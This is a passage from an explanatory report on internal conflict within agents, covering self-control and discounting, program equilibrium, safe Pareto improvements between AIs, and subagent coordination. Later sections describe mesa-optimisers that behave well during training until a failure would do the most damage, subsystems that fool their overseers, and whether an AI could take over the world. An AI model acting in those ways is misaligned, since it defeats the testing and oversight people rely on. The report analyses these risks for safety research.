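She still takes the smaller rewards when the bundle has four choices (79.2 against 78.5), but switches to the larger ones when it has five (83.0 against 82.1). In the first pair, the smaller reward is worth 10 more to her because it is the only immediate one. In every later pair the larger reward is worth slightly more, and by the fifth choice these differences add up to 11.

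Bundling choices does not change an exponential discounter's preference. If value halves each day, the values of the smaller and larger rewards are in the ratio 6 to 5 in every pair, so the ratio is the same for any sum of pairs. Over five choices, the totals are 61.9 for the smaller rewards and 51.6 for the larger ones. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie uses this to explain why writers since Aristotle have recommended deciding by general principles instead of case by case. If people discounted exponentially, both methods would lead to the same choice.

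Many economists prefer a compromise proposed by David Laibson, in which any delay cuts a reward's value once and further delay discounts it exponentially. Bundling can work under this model too. Suppose every delayed reward is worth half, however long the delay. In a single choice, an immediate 60 beats a delayed 100, which is worth only 50. When two such choices are bundled, the larger rewards win, with 50 + 50 = 100 against 60 + 30 = 90. Ainslie replies that such examples assume a person who is already patient about everything except the present moment, and that this patience needs explaining. He compares hyperbolic and exponential curves on which a reward of 10 is worth 1 when it is ten days away. Ten such rewards, spaced ten days apart with the first ten days away, are together worth 3.08 on the hyperbolic curve but only 1.11 on the exponential one, where the rewards after the first add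 little. The dispute over which curve is right therefore depends on how steeply people discount before they have learned any self-control.

### The "just this once" problem

Researchers have tested bundling by making people choose for a whole series in advance, but outside the laboratory hardly anyone has to. The person in our example can take the smaller reward of 60 today and resolve to wait on the four later occasions. That plan is worth 93.0 to her, compared with 83.0 for waiting every time. She can reason the same way on each later occasion and end up taking the smaller reward every time.

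Ainslie argues that she treats today's choice as a test case, because how she behaves now is her best evidence of how she will behave in future. If she gives in today, she has to expect to give in later too, so she is in effect comparing 82.1 with 83.0, and she waits. He calls this intertemporal bargaining. The parties are her successive selves, who share an interest in the long series of larger rewards but are each tempted by the smaller one within reach.

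The further ahead she looks, the less evidence a lapse must give about her later choices for waiting today to be worthwhile. Suppose she expects either to wait on every later occasion or to give in on every one. Giving in today gains her 10, and waiting on all four later occasions is worth 11 more to her than giving in on all four. Waiting today is therefore better only if giving in would lower the chance of later patience by about 91 percentage points, and one lapse is rarely such strong evidence. If she looks ahead to ten choices, 61 points are enough. A personal rule is thus easier to keep when it covers a long stretch of life.

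These selves are in much the same position as Tanya and Cinque. Today's self gets 10 more by taking the 60, whatever the later selves do, but from her point of view it is worse if they all take it than if none of them do. Ainslie and his colleague John Monterosso make the same point with a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today, so she may as well have a cigarette now. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette will do her no harm, so she may as well have it then too. She has a reason to refuse only while her future is in doubt, and Ainslie concludes that today's cigarette matters to her chiefly as a precedent.

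Whether a commitment holds then depends on what the person counts as a precedent. An alcoholic may tell herself that New Year's Eve is an exception, but she could say the same of her birthday, or of Saturdays. Ainslie thinks rules work best when there is a bright line, such as between some alcohol and none. He cites figures showing that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. His explanation is that everyone has to eat something, so dieters have no such line. Food differs from tobacco in many other ways, so the figures are only weak support for his view.

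A person who keeps such a rule looks from outside like a single patient agent with a stable goal. Ainslie admits, however, that nobody can predict her choices from her incentives alone. If she sees tonight as an exception, her choice may change even though the rewards are the same as yesterday. An observer also has to know how she classifies the occasion, which she may not know herself until it arrives.

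### Bargaining with selves who cannot reply

"Bargaining" may seem an odd word for what happens between a person's present and future selves. When people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, Tanya may stay silent because Cinque could punish her in the next round. Tomorrow's self cannot punish today's self and would gain nothing by doing so. Ainslie and Monterosso concede in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* that this makes the situation between selves a modified prisoner's dilemma.

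They reply that the later selves don't need to retaliate. A recovering alcoholic who has a drink today makes it harder for tomorrow's self to believe that she will be sober next month. Without that belief, tomorrow's self has little reason to turn down a drink, and she takes one purely for her own sake. Today's self cares to some extent about next month's sobriety, so the prospect of losing it deters her as a threat would. "Bargaining" is a loose term for this, since the selves exchange no offers, but they do have the incentives of bargainers.

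The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a harder objection, which Scott-Kakures considers still pressing. My abstaining yesterday is evidence that I will abstain today, but it doesn't give me a reason to. If I settle what to do by checking what I did last time, I seem to be predicting my behaviour when I should be deciding what to do. The dispute over how copies of one AI model should treat each other is similar, because an agent there also treats its own choice as evidence of choices it doesn't control. The objection applies only partly to the alcoholic, because today's drink actually causes tomorrow's pessimism.

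Bratman argues that people carry out plans by declining to reconsider them. Ainslie thinks that this can get someone through a moment of panic, but that a drug craving lasts for hours or days and makes them reconsider. Yet people sometimes consider a temptation directly and still refuse it. Ainslie also doubts that willpower is a kind of strength, like a muscle's, because this leaves unclear why the same person can resist cigarettes but not cake.

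But his own account has a gap. If the alcoholic already knows exactly how tempted she gets, she learns nothing from one more drink, and she could forgive herself and start the rule again in the morning. If she expects to do this, she loses nothing by lapsing, and the prospect no longer deters her.

### Self-reputation and compulsive rules

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004) try to explain why giving in today should make giving in tomorrow more likely. They build on Ainslie's work but find him elusive on this point. They assume that people don't know how strong their own will is. A person finds out when she is tempted, but afterwards she can't accurately recall how it felt, so she has to judge her willpower by what she did. This gives her a reputation with herself. A lapse changes what she believes about herself, and deciding to start afresh doesn't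 undo that.

Their model covers a weekend. Each morning she either takes it easy or starts a hard task, which she then finishes in the afternoon or gives up. Suppose, for illustration, that taking it easy is worth 2, giving up halfway is worth 3, and finishing is worth 8 minus 2 for the effort, or 6. To someone judging calmly, starting and finishing is best. But in the morning the immediate pleasure of taking it easy counts double, as 4. In the afternoon the effort feels like 4 to a strong-willed person and 5.3 to a weak-willed one, while finishing instead of giving up gains either of them 5 before effort is subtracted. If nothing else mattered, the strong-willed person would finish and the weak-willed one would give up.

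The model ends on Sunday, so nothing later affects her choice that day. She starts that morning only if she thinks it likely enough that she is strong-willed. If she puts that probability at p, starting is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), which reaches 4 when p is 1/3.

On Saturday afternoon the weak-willed person can feel that she is weak, but she knows that on Sunday she will remember only what she did. If she gives up, she will conclude on Sunday that she is weak and won't even start. She would then get 2 on Sunday instead of the 3 she could get by starting and giving up halfway. This loss of 1 is larger than the 0.3 by which the effort of finishing on Saturday seems to exceed the gain, so she finishes.

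If her earlier estimate of her own strength was at least 1/3, a weak-willed person would also have finished on Saturday. Her Sunday self knows this, so she learns nothing from having finished and keeps her estimate, which is high enough. If the estimate was only 1/5, a weak-willed person would have finished only half the time, so having finished raises it to 1/3, which is just high enough.

The rule also relies on her remembering her lapses. If the chance that she will remember giving up is less than one in three, the expected loss falls below 0.3, and a weak-willed person always gives up. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why people keep diaries of their lapses, or put cash for food and fun in separate envelopes, although nothing stops them from taking money from the wrong one. But after a lapse, the same person would rather forget it. As examples, Ainslie and Monterosso describe budgets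 from which money disappears without explanation and people who "eat like a bird" but gain weight.

Commitment devices can undermine personal rules. If strict parents force her to finish on Saturday, she learns nothing about her own will. If her estimate was 1/5, it stays there and she doesn't start on Sunday. Without their pressure, she might have finished on Saturday and gained enough confidence to try again.

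Rules can become compulsive when some days are harder than others. Ideally, a person would finish a task on ordinary days and stop when she is ill. Bénabou and Tirole call this a flexible rule, and it works if she is fairly confident in her will and can tell later that she really was ill. If she can't tell a real excuse from an invented one, stopping on a bad day looks like weakness. A strong-willed person may then press on to prove to herself that she is strong, even when the effort isn't worth it. With a bright-line rule, which allows no excuses, the weak-willed at least behave well on ordinary days. Under what Bénabou and Tirole call a compulsive rule, the strong-willed always persist, but the weak-willed give in even on ordinary days, so the rigidity doesn't improve self-control.

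The model is meant to explain people such as misers, workaholics and anorexics. In the model, they overvalue the present like everyone else, but they fear this tendency and guard against it so strongly that they seem to care more about the future. An observer who inferred their goals from their behaviour would get those goals wrong, and would be surprised when an outside guarantee of self-control made them relax. In some cases, the model also allows a person with the same preferences to settle into either a compulsive pattern or a more forgiving one, depending on how she would interpret a lapse.

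Ainslie and Monterosso explain compulsion differently. A rule works only if a person can tell whether she has kept it, so rules tend to form around things that are easy to count. Saving money is much easier to check than spending an evening well, so someone who relies heavily on rules can end up with plenty of savings but few good evenings. They also suggest that an occasional binge may serve even the long-term interests of someone whose rules have become too strict. Ainslie regards the imperfect memory in Bénabou and Tirole's model as a roundabout way to reach conclusions that follow directly from hyperbolic discount curves. But the model also explains why a single lapse should be informative, which the curves alone don't.

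### Programs that read one another

A person has little except her past behavior from which to predict what her later selves will do. Programs can in principle predict each other better, because one program can inspect another's code before acting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes an extreme case, which Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004 as "program equilibrium".

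Suppose Tanya and Cinque each hand in a program that reads the other program's code and then moves on their behalf. Both hand in the same program, which stays silent if the other program is identical to itself and confesses otherwise. The two programs match, so both stay silent and each prisoner gets 3. If Tanya hands in anything else, Cinque's program will confess, and she will get 1 at most. Neither can gain by switching programs alone, so mutual silence is now a Nash equilibrium, even though the prisoners play only once and nobody punishes a confession. It is also an equilibrium for both to hand in programs that always confess, since again neither can gain by switching alone.

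The programs compare their texts instead of predicting each other's choices. Prediction might never finish, because each program would have to predict the other's prediction of its own choice. Comparing two texts is quick, but it makes cooperation fragile, since one extra space in Cinque's program would make both confess. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes criticised this approach because the programs cooperate only with exact copies.

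Later work by Caspar Oesterheld, on which Di Giovanni and Clifton build, allows different programs to cooperate. A program can run the other one and copy its move, except for a small chance each time that it cooperates without running the other. That chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 1%, Tanya would average only 1.04 by always confessing against such a program, so she is better off cooperating.

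The same difficulty would arise with copies of a language model. Two copies with different instructions would fail a test that compared everything, including the instructions. They would pass a test that compared only the models, but their instructions might make them behave quite differently.

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides mutual silence. According to results known as folk theorems, any outcome the players can jointly bring about can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. Tanya could therefore submit a program that requires a shared coin toss, with both players silent on heads and only Tanya confessing on tails. Her expected payoff would be 4 and Cinque's 1.5, so he would do better to match her program than to get 1.

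An observer who has read two matching programs can predict what the pair will do without knowing what either prisoner wants. But the programs don't determine which deal the prisoners should commit to. If Cinque submits Tanya's program with the roles swapped, so that he gets 4, the programs don't match and each prisoner gets 1.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

So far both sides have known the payoffs, but deals also fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. Di Giovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries, here called North and South, on the verge of war over territory. North will offer South a share, and if South refuses, they will fight. North doesn't know whether South's army is strong or weak.

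Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. A strong South wins 70% of the time and so expects 60 from war. A weak South wins 30% of the time and expects 20. North thinks there is a 10% chance that South is strong. If North offers 60, South always accepts and North keeps 40. If North offers 20, a weak South accepts and North keeps 80, while a strong South fights and North expects 20. The low offer is worth 74 to North on average, so North makes it. If South turns out to be strong, the two sides fight, although both would have preferred a peaceful split of 65 to South and 35 to North.

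South could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which North could then attack. So South may keep them out even if it is strong and could prove it, because it can't control how North uses what they find.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's remedy is a program that makes disclosure conditional as well. South's program reveals everything, but only to a program that has committed itself to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. It tells any other program nothing and penalizes it. Secrecy also helps keep the penalty effective, because a country that already knew the weak point would be harder to punish. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if each side, whatever its secret, expects to get at least as much as the other could limit it to. Without verified disclosure,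 a deal must also give neither side a reason to lie about its secret, and in some well-known bargaining problems no efficient deal meets that condition.

The assumptions are strong. Each side must be able to verify the other's commitments and secrets, and they must agree on how likely each secret was to begin with. Di Giovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on how well self-interested agents could cooperate, and in 2023 they said these abilities were beyond existing systems.

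### When both sides commit too soon

Commitment can also cause a conflict that neither side wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent such conflicts between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, and neither can quickly verify what the other has done.

Suppose the resource is worth 100, and a fight would destroy 60 and leave 40 for the winner. The AIs are evenly matched, so each expects 20 from a fight. If the first AI locks in a demand for 60 and the second sees this in time, the second does better to accept 40 than to fight. Each AI therefore gains by committing first, so both have a reason to hurry. Because of the delay, both may lock in a demand for 60 before either learns of the other's commitment. Their demands then add up to 120, and they fight. Each would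 prefer an equal split, or even accepting 40, but each has made itself unable to back down.

More careful programs could avoid this accident by making their demands depend on what the other has committed to. They might still disagree about the terms, as Tanya and Cinque's mirror-image programs did. Nash's bargaining formula would give each AI 50, but only if both accepted it, and the Center doubts that even advanced AIs would always agree on what is fair.

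### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center's preferred remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2021. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents keep the same demands and try to reduce the harm when those demands clash.

In one version, the two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to simulate the war and honour the result if they fail to reach a deal. Nothing is destroyed, so the winner receives all 100 and each side expects 50 instead of 20. The Center mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

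Another version uses a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI values a factory and expects others to threaten it. The AI builds a successor that cares slightly more about a worthless statue than about the factory, and that gives in to threats against the statue exactly when the original would have given in to threats against the factory. An extortionist will now threaten the statue instead. They get no less than before, and if they carry out the threat, they destroy the statue rather than the factory.

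Simulating the war instead of fighting it can also make the AIs less willing to concede. An AI facing a demand for 60 would accept the remaining 40 if a real war would leave it with only 20, but it does better to refuse if it expects 50 from a simulated one. If both AIs reason this way, neither ever concedes, and each may open with a higher demand than it would otherwise have made. To prevent this, each has to commit to bargaining as if the war were still real. The other must be able to check that commitment, or it will suspect that taking part in the simulation means facing a tougher opponent.

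It isn't settled what they should check. One proposal is that an AI's demands should be the same whether or not its counterpart agrees to simulate a war instead of fighting one. A stricter proposal is that they should be the same as if the AI had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse. An AI that demands 60 from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known that it might face a real war. The Center considers the argument for the stricter test less clear, but some researchers think the test is important. Without it, they argue, an AI that counts on a simulated war might provoke a real one with opponents who won't simulate.

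The agents also have to choose among possible improvements. In the example, avoiding war saves 60, and each AI may insist on a procedure that gives it most of the savings, which creates a new bargaining problem. Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that under certain conditions each agent would, in its own interest, settle on the same improvement. That improvement leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded in full, so each of the two AIs would get at least 40. The Center lists the conditions it still wants to relax or understand better. The agents must choose their commitments independently, though unpublished work at the Center suggests that this may not be essential. Each must expect that opponents who refuse to take part won't bargain harder as a result. Each must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to commitments that nobody made, which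 is much harder than checking what it does in the actual case.

An earlier decision can rule out such an arrangement even when every agent would gain from it. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers will first make cruder commitments that prevent this. Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it commits to any demands, since an agent that doesn't care about the statue has little reason to keep its demands modest when the statue is what it stands to lose. A sensible safety rule could also block surrogate goals. If developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt one. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals that applies only when the AI cannot consult anyone.

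## Theory: rule by one part, and whether internal conflict lasts

Bargains need enforcement, and a personal rule holds only while a person takes one lapse as a sign of more to come. Domination, where one part decides everything, seems to avoid both problems. If Tanya controlled both prisoners' moves, for example, the other parts wouldn't have to agree on weights, keep promises or read one another's code. In Harsanyi's terms, the ruling part has a weight of 1 and the others have 0.

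### A voting cycle and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting gives every part an equal say, but it can leave the group with no consistent goal. Suppose three parts, P, Q and R, rank three options as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | x | y | z |
| **Q** | y | z | x |
| **R** | z | x | y |

P and R prefer x to y, P and Q prefer y to z, and Q and R prefer z to x. The group therefore prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each by two votes to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because x would need a higher number than y, y a higher number than z, and z a higher number than x. The group is also open to a money pump. Suppose it has z and will pay a penny for any swap that a majority supports. It pays to swap z for y, then y for x, then x for z, and ends up with z again and three pennies fewer.

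If P always decides, the group ranks x above y and y above z, and it stops trading once it has x. The dictator has to stay the same, because if a lottery picks a new one for each swap, every swap in the circle still has a two in three chance of being accepted.

Kaj Sotala, who models the mind as a collection of sub-agents, points out in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* that many ways of combining agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ordering. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much stronger result in 1951. It applies to a finite group of at least two members ranking at least three options. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of member rankings into one consistent group ranking of all the options, with ties allowed, and that meet two conditions. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of any two options must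 depend only on how the members rank those two. He proved that every such rule has a dictator, a member whose preference between any two options becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer.

A group can act as one agent without a dictator if it gives up one of Arrow's conditions. Suppose each member gives 2 points to its best option, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. In the table, all three options get 3 points. If Q then moves x above z, x gets 4 points and y still gets 3, so the group now prefers x to y even though no member has changed their ranking of those two. Arrow's second condition forbids this. But where Q ranked z was a clue to how strongly Q preferred y to x, and one could reasonably want the group to use it. Harsanyi's weighted sum uses much more of this kind of information because it includes each member's full utility function. The pizza committee avoids Arrow's result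 in a different way, by leaving some options unranked. With these three members it would never trade, because there is no pair of options that all three rank the same way.

Cycles may also be rare. Three members can rank three options in 216 ways, leaving out ties, and majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of them. Cycles never occur if the options lie on a line, such as temperatures for a room, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

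A dictator guarantees a consistent ranking only if the dictator's own preferences are consistent. If the ruling part's preferences reverse as a reward gets closer, the whole group's preferences will reverse too. The ruling part may also have parts of its own, and then a theory must also explain how those parts come to act as one.

### What the ruler doesn't know

A group's members usually know things that its ruler doesn't. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) applies the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about central planning to systems in general. Hayek argued that a planner's orders prevent people from adapting to local conditions that the planner knows nothing about.

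The ruler can ask the other parts for information, but they may have reasons to mislead it. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among systems that perform different tasks. The systems compete for these resources, and each has information about its own needs that the coordinator lacks.

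Suppose the coordinator has 10 units to share between two systems, each of which needs either 3 or 7. If one needs 7 and the other 3, there is exactly enough. But if there is no penalty for large requests, both will ask for 7 every time. The coordinator can't tell who is exaggerating, and if it gives each system 5, the task that needs 7 fails. It could penalize large requests, for instance by giving a system less tomorrow if it asks for a lot today. The coordinator is then offering terms instead of simply giving orders, and its problem is much like the one Ngo hopes to solve with incentive-compatible procedures.

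Relying on one part also creates a single point of failure. A swarm directed by one drone falls apart if that drone is damaged, whereas drones that coordinate with their neighbours can carry on. Bennett also cites the military practice of "mission command", which lets the units closest to events depart from detailed orders to serve the commander's broader aim. He describes these cases as aids to intuition, not as evidence. Still, they suggest what could go wrong with an AI coordinator, which may know less than the agents under it about how each task is going.

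### Control as a prize

Some part or procedure has to decide which sub-agent is in charge, and Sotala describes what can happen when it decides badly. Suppose an AI wants to take over the world and gives most of its priority to a subsystem that works on nanotechnology. The subsystem keeps studying minute theoretical details long after they have stopped mattering to the plan. Other subsystems may recognize this, but if they can't influence how the AI sets priorities, the nanotechnology subsystem stays in charge and the AI does nothing else.

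In the essay on coherence, Sotala defines a coherent agent roughly as one that switches to a better strategy for its goals once it becomes aware of one. This AI does not meet that definition, even though some of its parts are aware of a better strategy. An observer could easily predict its behaviour, but only by assuming that its goal is to study nanotechnology.

Letting the other subsystems influence the priorities creates the opposite problem. Each then has a reason to take over priority-setting and stay in charge, whether or not its work is still useful. Sotala compares this to Minsky's account of sub-agents that bid against one another. If the highest bidder takes control and bids cost nothing, every sub-agent should bid as high as it can, so the bids carry no information about whose work matters. Making sub-agents pay would help, because one that kept overbidding would run out of funds,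 but they would then have a reason to tamper with the system that tracks those funds.

Minsky's principle that agents weaken when their subordinates stay in conflict with one another doesn't help either, because the nanotechnology subsystem has no internal conflict and so should stay strong.

Sub-agents can also compete for control of the voting procedure. If P, Q and R vote first between x and y, and then between the winner and z, z wins. If they start with y against z, x wins, and if they start with z against x, y wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome, even without having a vote.

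### When no plan suits every part

A ruler can also ask for more than its parts can jointly deliver. Bennett represents each part by the set of policies under which it can do its job. The group can act as one only if at least one policy belongs to every part's set. Suppose P can work under policies A, B or C, Q under B, C or D, and R under C, D or E. Only C suits all three. If the ruler forbids R to use C, or conditions change so that R can't use it, the three parts no longer share a policy. P and Q can still work together under B, but R has to act separately. Bennett calls a subset of parts that can still function together a splinter.

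Bennett compares this to cancer. On one account, cells that lose contact with the signals that organise the body also lose their role in it, revert to more primitive behaviour, and pursue their own lower-level goals while the rest of the body carries on. He proposes constraining the parts only as much as the purpose of the whole requires, so that they are likely to still share some policy when conditions get worse.

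Much of this follows from the definitions. If no policy suits every part, whatever the group does will leave some part out. The formal result doesn't show that the excluded part will act against the others, and Bennett says he uses "cancer-like" only as an analogy. The danger also depends on the parts being able to act by themselves. Bennett notes that a graphics processor removed from a computer doesn't go on pursuing the system's goals or any others. Parts like that won't act against the ruling part, however tightly it constrains them.

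A ruling part may still lose flexibility by tightly controlling the others. Bennett proves a limit on how adaptable one layer of a system can be, given how many possibilities the layer below leaves open. If the lower layer leaves n possibilities open, the upper layer can form at most 2ⁿ combinations of them, which is 8 when n is 3 and 1,024 when n is 10. Tight control can therefore reduce what the ruling part is able to do by leaving fewer possibilities open below it. But the result doesn't show that loosening control will make the system more adaptable, because it is only an upper limit.

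### Subgoals that stop serving the main goal

Perhaps a ruler could avoid unruly parts by creating all its parts itself. It would then have to keep them from working against each other or pursuing goals that nobody intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, calls this problem subsystem alignment.

MIRI gives the example of an agent that builds houses and delegates the stairs to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it might use up the timber meant for the walls, so it should want stairs only as part of a house. But if it has to know everything that makes a house good, it becomes a second house-builder, and the agent saves no work by delegating.

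People who design groups of learning agents face the same trade-off. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the designer gives each agent a private utility function to maximise and wants the agents' joint behaviour to score well on a "world utility". The agents must not work against one another, and each must have a problem simple enough to learn. These aims typically conflict, because a private utility function that accounts for every clash with the other agents is too complex to optimise easily. But according to *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, when simple utility maximisers constrain one another in a network, their conflicting interests generally keep them from reaching the highest total utility.

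The ruling part also has to check that the other parts do what it tells them. MIRI asks how to get a subsystem to do a task rather than just convince the rest of the system that it is doing it. In its example, an agent has one subsystem that forms accurate beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to track its own success. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the other, fooling the other may be easier than succeeding. MIRI admits that treating the two as separate agents isn't very realistic, but concludes that a design shouldn't depend on its parts staying equally powerful, and that an agent shouldn't count on outsmarting its own subsystems.

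MIRI thinks these problems might not be very hard to solve for subsystems that people design completely, or for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly. But nobody can design everything this way. At some point designers have to search through many possible solutions and keep whatever works, as machine learning does. A powerful enough search may find a solution that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Such a solution is called a mesa-optimiser. Its goal has to serve the original goal in the cases the search checks, but will probably be simpler. For example, a search for something that makes pizza might find something whose goal is to knead dough.

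A mesa-optimiser might also work out that it is being trained, and behave well only until training ends. Testing can't completely rule this out. Suppose a safe program outputs 1 forever, an unsafe one eventually outputs 0, and nobody can understand the code. Even a million 1s don't show that the next output won't be 0. As programs get longer, the number of outputs that must be checked to be certain grows faster than any computable function. People rely on far weaker evidence all the time, but ordinary faults aren't timed to appear after testing. A mesa-optimiser with a different objective from the one it was trained on could behave well until a failure would do the most damage.

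The argument establishes a possibility, and MIRI cites human evolution as evidence that the possibility is real. Human drives broadly promoted reproduction, but people want many other things, and some people have come to understand evolution and even manipulate it.

### Conflict in a well-designed brain

Natural selection may not remove conflict within a brain, even though such conflict seems to waste effort. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) modelled behaviour mathematically as a mapping from an animal's possible states to its responses. They limited how much computation the animal's decision-making system could perform and used game theory to define conflict between the system's parts. They found that the best system within such limits can contain "selfish" agents that are in conflict with one another, even though the whole system has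 a single purpose.

A toy example, made up for this report, shows how conflict might save computation. An animal can eat or hide. Eating earns points equal to its hunger, and hiding earns points equal to the danger, both measured from 0 to 9. A table of the best response to every combination would have 100 entries. Instead of using a table, the animal could have one part that always pushes for eating, with strength equal to its hunger, and another that always pushes for hiding, with strength equal to the danger. If the stronger push wins, the animal always does what is best for it, although the two parts never agree.

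This arrangement fails if the feeding part can exaggerate the animal's hunger, just as the coordinator's plan failed when both systems asked for 7. The example also doesn't show that conflict is necessary, since we could describe the two parts as gauges and the contest between them as a comparison. Speed is another possible reason for having rival parts. The essay *selection processes for subagents* considers an animal that must fight or flee before it can tell how strong or fast a predator is. With so little time to decide, it may benefit from running separate processes for fighting and fleeing in parallel.

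Livnat and Pippenger conclude that conflict can emerge within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective. So rewarding only the whole's performance doesn't guarantee that its parts will stop competing. The same should hold for an AI system if training rewards only its overall performance and its computation is limited, though their paper is about animals and people. They show only that an optimal system can contain conflict, which leaves open how often it does. Such a system serves its single purpose as well as its limited computation allows, so an observer who knows that purpose may predict its behavior well and never notice the conflict.

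Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, found that under a wide range of limits on computation, even the best possible decision-maker makes systematic mistakes on almost all behavioural tasks. Counting gives a rough idea of why. If an animal can observe five yes-or-no facts, it can be in 32 states. If one of two responses is correct in each state, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible tasks. If 20 yes-or-no choices are enough to specify the animal's brain, there are only about a million possible brains, so at most about one task in 4,000 has a brain that performs it perfectly. On any other task, even the best available brain goes wrong in the same states every time. An observer might take these repeated mistakes for a second goal.

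*Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* presents a theoretical model in which conflicts of interest between members can make a group's collective computation more accurate. The model builds on research into how a group of primates works out its power structure.

### Whether advanced AI will be too divided to pursue a goal

Some people argue that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an AI, will have too much internal conflict to pursue a single goal. If they are right, we should worry less about an AI that rapidly improves itself and then turns the whole world to one purpose, such as making paperclips.

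Two texts support the premise that complex systems are divided. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes how genomes, organisms, minds, corporations and governments delegate goals to sub-agents that have conflicting goals of their own, and argues that advanced AI could do the same. *Intrasystem Conflict Causes*, an appendix to a textbook on AI safety, suggests that such conflict may stop an AI system from behaving as a unified agent.

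But a system that fails to pursue its original goal may pursue another one instead. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes goals that emerge within a system and subvert or replace its original one. A government agency that has abandoned its mission can still defend its budget single-mindedly for decades. The reassuring argument works only if the parts obstruct one another so much that no goal prevails, and examples of distorted goals don't show that this happens.

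Sotala agrees that internal conflict is a serious obstacle, but replies that people and organisations still act largely as if they had unified goals, even though they often act against those goals too. This is a good reply to the claim that complexity makes unified action impossible, but acting largely as if unified may not be enough for a very long plan. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of failing because of internal conflict, the plan succeeds 37% of the time. At 5%, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. These figures hold only if any single failure ends the plan, and people and companies often notice failures and try again.

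Sotala adds that people vary widely in how unified they are. In his view, trauma makes people less unified, while therapy and some kinds of meditation can make them considerably more so, and someone designing a mind could build in mechanisms with similar effects. He also thinks much human inconsistency evolved for social reasons. If others punish a trait, people benefit from suppressing it in public while keeping the desire to express it when nobody is looking. An AI trained for one goal would have no such incentive.

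Whether training rewards consistency more than evolution did therefore depends on the training. Sotala expects an AI that learned among other agents, under social pressures like ours, to be almost as inconsistent as people are. He thinks the same might be true of an AI trained, as ChatGPT was, to give answers that most people find acceptable, even when those answers contradict one another. Removing the social incentives wouldn't remove every source of conflict, because Livnat and Pippenger's selfish agents and MIRI's mesa-optimisers can both appear in a system with one purpose. Training for a single goal is a better reason to expect an AI to behave consistently during training than to expect its parts to share a goal.

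Sotala doubts that unity will come easily. Human brains have evolved for a very long time, yet many people still develop mental illnesses that keep them from achieving almost any of their goals. It may also be impossible to calculate an ideal balance between sub-agents in advance, because the right balance depends on the environment. Hunger, fatigue and fear shift people's priorities, and an obsession can ruin someone's life or, if it is with programming, lead to a career. A developer could look for a good balance by trial and error in a simulation, but would learn little if the simulation didn't resemble the real world closely enough.

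He concludes that the first superintelligent AI will probably be too internally misaligned to achieve anything as complex as taking over the world. He doesn't find this very comforting, because he expects that AI can become far more unified than people ever could, and that one of the many developers building their own systems will eventually succeed.

His arithmetic holds if the attempts are independent and each has some chance of success. At 2% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% after 50 attempts and 98% after 200. But systems built in similar ways may share the same flaws, in which case 200 attempts would be little more likely to produce a success than a few. Early failures could also alarm people enough to make them stop, or give them time to prepare defences. However, customers pay for systems that can finish long tasks, so developers have a reason to keep the more unified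 designs and drop the others, which would improve the odds with each new generation.

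## A formal test of whether a group is one agent

A group whose members conflict may still act as one agent. The animal that ate or hid according to the stronger of two pushes had an internal conflict, yet a single goal predicted everything it did. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on whether the members agree. It compares a detailed model of the group, which includes every member, with a simpler model in which one rational decision-maker replaces some or all of them. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts how the group responds to every change under consideration, such as a change in what the members want or what their actions lead to.

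### Causal games and causal abstraction

The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs in which arrows show what directly affects what. Each item has a mechanism, the rule that produces it. The mechanism for a decision is a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the decision-maker can see.

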